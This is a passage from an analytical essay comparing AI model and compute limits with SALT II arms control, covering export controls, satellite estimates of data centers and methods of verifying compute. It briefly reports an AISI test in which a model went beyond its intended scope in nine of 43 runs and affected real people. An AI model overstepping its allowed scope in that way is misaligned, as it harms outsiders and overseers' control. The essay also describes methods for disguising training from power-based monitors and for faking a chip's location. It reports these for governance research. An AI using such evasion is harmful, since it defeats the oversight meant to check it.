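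The courts have split over the designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

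A developer's limits resemble the Soviet assurances on the Backfire because both restrict how someone uses a system rather than how many exist. Anthropic's limits are in one respect better evidence of sincerity than Brezhnev's promises. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, while the Soviet Union gave up very little by making its promises.

The limits would do little to reassure a rival country, though. Anthropic made its demands of the US government, and China would have no right to enforce them. The Pentagon had rejected the restrictions, so the United States could hardly offer them to China as American policy. The Pentagon could also buy models from developers with fewer conditions. A foreign government could infer at most that one supplier had refused certain uses, at least for a time.

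### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has also singled out models by name. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, contrasts the forced withdrawal with an executive order of the same month. The order asked developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but called the arrangement voluntary and said it did not create a licensing requirement.

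The Commerce Department's action was closer to SALT II's list of bombers than to a compute threshold. But the two superpowers had agreed on their list and published it, so each knew which aircraft counted. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so developers and foreign governments could only guess which model might be next.

A list of models would also go out of date quickly. The Bear bomber was on the SALT II list in 1979, and a newer version was on New START's list more than thirty years later. By contrast, Anthropic released version 5.1 of its strongest model in September 2026 and version 5.2 by mid-November. A treaty would need a clause covering "similar or superior" successors, like the one in SALT II, and the parties would have to apply it several times a year.

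### How models differ from aircraft

The comparison with the Backfire has serious limits, first because AI developers often know less about their systems than the Soviets knew about the bomber. The Americans were uncertain of its range, but Tupolev's engineers knew how much fuel it held, and Brezhnev could have learned the true range by asking. Developers often find out what a model will do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. When AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 in 2026, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, but nobody had intended those actions.

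This weakens any assurance about a model, because a government could promise in good faith that the model lacked a dangerous ability and be wrong. It also weakens the case for counting every doubtful system to push its owner to remove the doubt, because a developer may not know how to build a model that is useful to engineers but provably unable to help an attacker.

Ownership is another difference. The Soviet state owned the Backfires, the factory and the airfields, so Brezhnev could make promises about all of them, and the limits on bombers needed only orders to the air force. Private companies own the leading American models, sell them abroad and compete with one another. The US government can still control these companies to some extent, as the order of June 2026 showed, but its dispute with Anthropic showed how much a company and its government can disagree about what a model is for.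 A treaty on models would need domestic laws to bind the companies.

AI models differ from bombers most in how easily they can be copied. Photo interpreters could count the Backfires on their airfields, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in hours, store anywhere and send across a border without moving anything a satellite could see. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and no later treaty can recall them all. Reductions would be just as hard to confirm. A country can show that it has scrapped a bomber by leaving the cut-up pieces in the open for the other side to photograph, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

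The most useful part of the Soviet assurances, the limit of 30 aircraft a year, also has no equivalent for AI models because they can be copied. A single model can run as one copy or as a hundred thousand, and its owner can change the number in an afternoon. A ceiling of ten models would therefore limit the variety of a country's AI systems, but the amount of work they could do would still depend on how many chips were available to run them.

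## Computing power shared by civilian and military users

Every running copy of a model needs chips, which can't be copied the way software can. A treaty could therefore limit compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Chips are expensive, only a few companies make the best ones, and the largest clusters fill buildings that satellites can photograph, as they can missile silos.

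A cluster, a group of chips wired together to work as one machine, can switch quickly from one job to another. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a large open model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, and chips inside a data center often exchange 400 gigabits per second or more. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would load in about 16 seconds. Reorganizing the work of a whole site would take longer, perhaps hours, but still less than the months Soviet bomber crews would have needed to learn in-flight refueling.

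### What a satellite shows of a data center

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the size of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. Their method was much like that of the American photo interpreters who watched the Backfire factory. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units around the buildings and used the count to estimate the power available for computing. They left out one zone of the campus because it had far fewer cooling towers, although its buildings were nearly identical. At other buildings, colored "ghosts" around the fans in one image showed that the fans were turning.

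Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the number of chips in the buildings from their electrical power, assuming that Huawei filled them with chips it sold about four months earlier. This gives 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold spread that is much wider than in the Backfire counts. The estimate also relies on a report that about 76 percent of the area's equipment racks are in use, which satellites could not confirm.

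Most chips are at less conspicuous sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that 13 large American data centers held only about 15 percent of the computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centers. Tracking is easier because few companies make the chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

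### Four units for counting compute

The simplest unit of computing power is the chip, but a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Operations per second measure that work directly, and H100-equivalents express it on a more convenient scale. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. By this method, Huawei's 910C equals about 0.76 H100s and Nvidia's B200 about 2.5. Megawatts measure the electricity available to the computing equipment, which is the easiest quantity for outsiders to estimate.

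The table compares Horinger with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, using figures from Cottier and Bye and from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Unit | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 113,000 | about 440,000 | 26% |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 7% |

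Huawei's chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work, so Horinger's size relative to its rival is more than three times as large when measured in chips as when measured in H100-equivalents. Under a ceiling, China would prefer to count H100-equivalents and the United States would prefer to count chips or megawatts, because each would want its own total to look small.

The unit of measurement can change which site ranks as the largest. Cottier and Bye call Colossus 2 the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a New Carlisle site shared by Anthropic and Amazon first, with about 1,037 megawatts.

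A chip's operations per second also depend on the length of the numbers it processes. Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI* that China aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Reaching that capacity would take about 4.5 million H100s at their standard 32-bit speed of about 67 trillion operations per second. An official who mistook the figure for 8-bit operations would estimate about 150,000 H100s.

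Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents leaves out differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but its faster memory lets it run large models more quickly.

Any fixed ceiling would also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in three and a half years.

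### An invented example

Suppose two states agree to measure computing power in H100-equivalents and want to compare their strength. The numbers here are invented. State A has 10 million H100-equivalents and declares 0.5 million of them military. State B has 4 million and declares 1.5 million military.

| Rule | State A | State B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count declared military compute only | 0.50 million | 1.50 million | B, by 3 to 1 |
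| Count everything | 10.00 million | 4.00 million | A, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Count civilian compute at one-tenth | 1.45 million | 1.75 million | B |
| Count civilian compute at one-quarter | 2.88 million | 2.13 million | A |

The last two rows count military compute in full and multiply civilian compute by a weight, w. State A's total is then 0.5 + 9.5w and State B's is 1.5 + 2.5w. The totals are equal when w is one-seventh. State B is ahead at lower weights and State A at higher ones.

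With a ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents for each side, the counting rule would determine how much each state had to remove. If only declared military compute counted, neither would have to remove any. If all compute counted, A would have to remove 8 million and B 2 million. If civilian compute counted at one-quarter weight, A could comply by removing 3.5 million civilian H100-equivalents and B by removing 0.5 million.

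The weight should represent the share of civilian compute that a state would turn to military work in a crisis. Nobody could measure that share, and counting a Backfire as three-fourths of a strategic weapon had the same problem. A's negotiators would argue for a low weight, pointing to the banks and hospitals that depend on its data centers, and B's would argue for a high one.

Counting only declared military compute is the least stable of the rules, though it seems to avoid the argument. State A could overtake B without changing any building, by reassigning slightly more than 1 million of its 9.5 million civilian H100-equivalents to military use. B could cut its declared total just as easily by moving military work to a commercial data center.

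### Civilian and military customers

States already mix civilian and military computing. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Alongside its contract with Anthropic, it made similar AI deals in July 2025 with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI).

SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI lists the site's users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor. The site therefore serves both a company that won a Pentagon contract and one that the Pentagon later designated a supply-chain risk. The list does not show whether any of the work there is military, and satellite images could not either.

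The evidence on China is more limited. Reuters reported in January 2024, based on public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips from little-known suppliers. Those purchases show that the military buys from the civilian market but give little indication of how much. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a diverse set of users. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless the companies supplying that compute identify their customers.

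Customers may also be in a different country from the chips they use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that Chinese users rent remotely at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Those chips would count toward the host countries' totals if classified by location, but toward China's if classified by user. SALT negotiators had a similar argument about American aircraft based in Europe.

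### Export controls by chip and by customer

American export controls already classify compute in two ways. One is by performance. Since October 2023 the main measure has been a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip usually does about half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long, so multiplying by length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. An H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

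Nvidia designed products to fit under these thresholds. The first rules, in October 2022, also limited the speed of links between chips, so the company sold versions with slower links in China. After the 2023 revision dropped that limit, Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory that suits it to running trained models. In this respect, the H20 resembles a weapon designed to fall just outside an arms treaty's definition.

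The export limits have since changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licenses for the H20, and that summer it allowed sales again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also announced tighter controls, under which advanced chips bound for five more countries would need licenses, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

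The second classification is by customer. Exporters need a license to sell to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and they must investigate warning signs about any buyer. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that Nvidia and server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a reseller takes over, unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips.

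Even identifying the customer can be difficult. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. US officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

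Some chips are smuggled past the controls. EconoTimes describes five American prosecutions over alleged smuggling to China, involving routes through Southeast Asia, relabeled goods and companies that looked legitimate. In a 2026 case, Avellar and Grunewald write, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of replacing smuggled servers with dummies that had the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

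Prosecutions are a poor guide to how many chips are smuggled, because they depend on how hard the government looks. Insiders told CBS News that senior officials had impeded investigations (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). The scale of shipments to China was still unknown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in December (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026). A treaty count based on sales records would assign smuggled chips to the wrong country.

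### Declarations and the checks on them

The most detailed plan for checking compute comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and it proceeds in five steps:

1. Each state declares its large clusters and what it used them for.
2. The verifier checks that the declared work took place, for example by repeating random segments of a training run to see whether the results match.
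3. The verifier tests whether the declared models, data and code obey the agreed rules.
4. The verifier compares the declared work with the total the chips could have done, to find hidden work at known sites.
5. The verifier looks for undeclared clusters, mainly by following samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

The fourth step is to compare a site's total chip-hours with those used by its declared work. For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 65 million, the remaining 7 million would be enough to run almost 10,000 chips on something else for the whole month.

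The obvious objection is that the declarations would expose some of the most valuable information a company or government owns. Baker and colleagues propose to repeat the work on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and secure the chips, and the owner would control what information left the cluster, ideally little more than a pass or fail result. They also suggest interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, because large AI projects involve hundreds of people. A government could get around the interviews and whistleblower channels by giving a secret project to a small, loyal staff.

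Cost is the other objection. Security features inside the chips would show most clearly what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues think current chips are probably not secure enough. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would be cheaper, but precise monitoring might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

The third step is the hardest for a limit on military use. Baker and colleagues suggest that negotiators could restrict models specialized for military purposes by limiting the weapons data in their training. They add that small models, which would fall below the size the plan covers, may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A general-purpose model could also help choose targets without any special training. The earlier survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* focused on unauthorized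 development and left the detection of banned uses, including military ones, to future work.

### Checks on location and workload

It may be easier to find out where a chip is than what it does. Avellar and Grunewald describe one method in which trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

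By contrast, Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checking a customer's declared use against its line of business. That method might expose a furniture dealer that ordered 5,000 AI chips, but it would not help with a cloud company, whose business is renting chips to others.

Electrical measurements can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports a test that used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip to record its current for five seconds at a time. Software used these recordings to identify whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI, with 97 percent accuracy on models new to the software. Training was recognizable because the chip regularly pauses its heavier calculations to update the model's parameters, which changes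 the pattern of its power use.

They then tried to disguise training in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth, which scattered small updates among ordinary uses of a model, escaped more often until they added a special rule. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had noted a few months earlier that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. These results partly fill that gap, but they come from a single chip, and the probe requires access to the building.

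*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a stricter check that compares a chip's current with the pattern expected from the declared work. An operator hiding something would have to imitate the declared job's pattern, which is harder than making training look like something else.

None of these experiments tried to separate civilian from military work. A model that sorts insurance claims and one that sorts intelligence reports would probably draw power similarly, because the chip does the same kind of arithmetic for both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, notes that computing power is much more dual-use than the fissile material in nuclear weapons.

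To judge the purpose of the computing, a verifier would have to examine what users ask a model to do. Scher and Thiergart suggest that every request and answer could pass through a small filter that reports only whether the content is permitted. They think the filter would add less than 10 percent to the cost of running the model. It might work even if it missed many violations, since serious misuse would probably take many requests. They expect a ban on all cybersecurity questions to be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive hacking, which requires judging intent. Someone would also have to inspect the flagged requests, and no defense ministry would want a foreign inspector to read its requests.

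### Limits on the links between chips

The proposal closest to the visible differences in SALT II, from Scher and Thiergart, would divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between them. The pods could run finished models but could not efficiently train a large one together.

This works because training a model moves far more data than running it does. If many pods train a model of 405 billion parameters together in the usual way, each has to send an update for every parameter after every batch of text. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A pod running the model mainly needs to receive text, which takes about 85 kilobytes per second. The rate for training is about 1.5 million times higher.

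Newer training methods send smaller updates less often. Scher and Thiergart assume these methods could reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but still about 100 times too slow for training. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative, and another way of dividing the work between pods would leave a much smaller margin.

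An inspector could check the networking equipment and its switch, then leave cameras to watch them, without seeing any code or data. However, loading the model over the slow link would take 75 days, so operators would need the fast link perhaps once every two days. The pods might also be unable to handle images or video efficiently.

The slow link is functional in the treaty's sense because it changes what the cluster can do. It is also observable, but only from inside the building. An owner who decided to leave the treaty could restore the fast links much more quickly than the Soviet Union could have built a tanker fleet.

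The link limit prevents a pod from training a large model, but the pod could still run one, including to plan air strikes. The limit therefore doesn't separate civilian from military work. A cluster also has no part that is needed only for the military mission.

States could put their military compute in separate buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, since inspectors might otherwise learn secrets unrelated to AI. This separation would make inspections of the civilian sites more acceptable. But it would show only who owned a data center, not who was using it, and a military could still rent civilian chips over a network.
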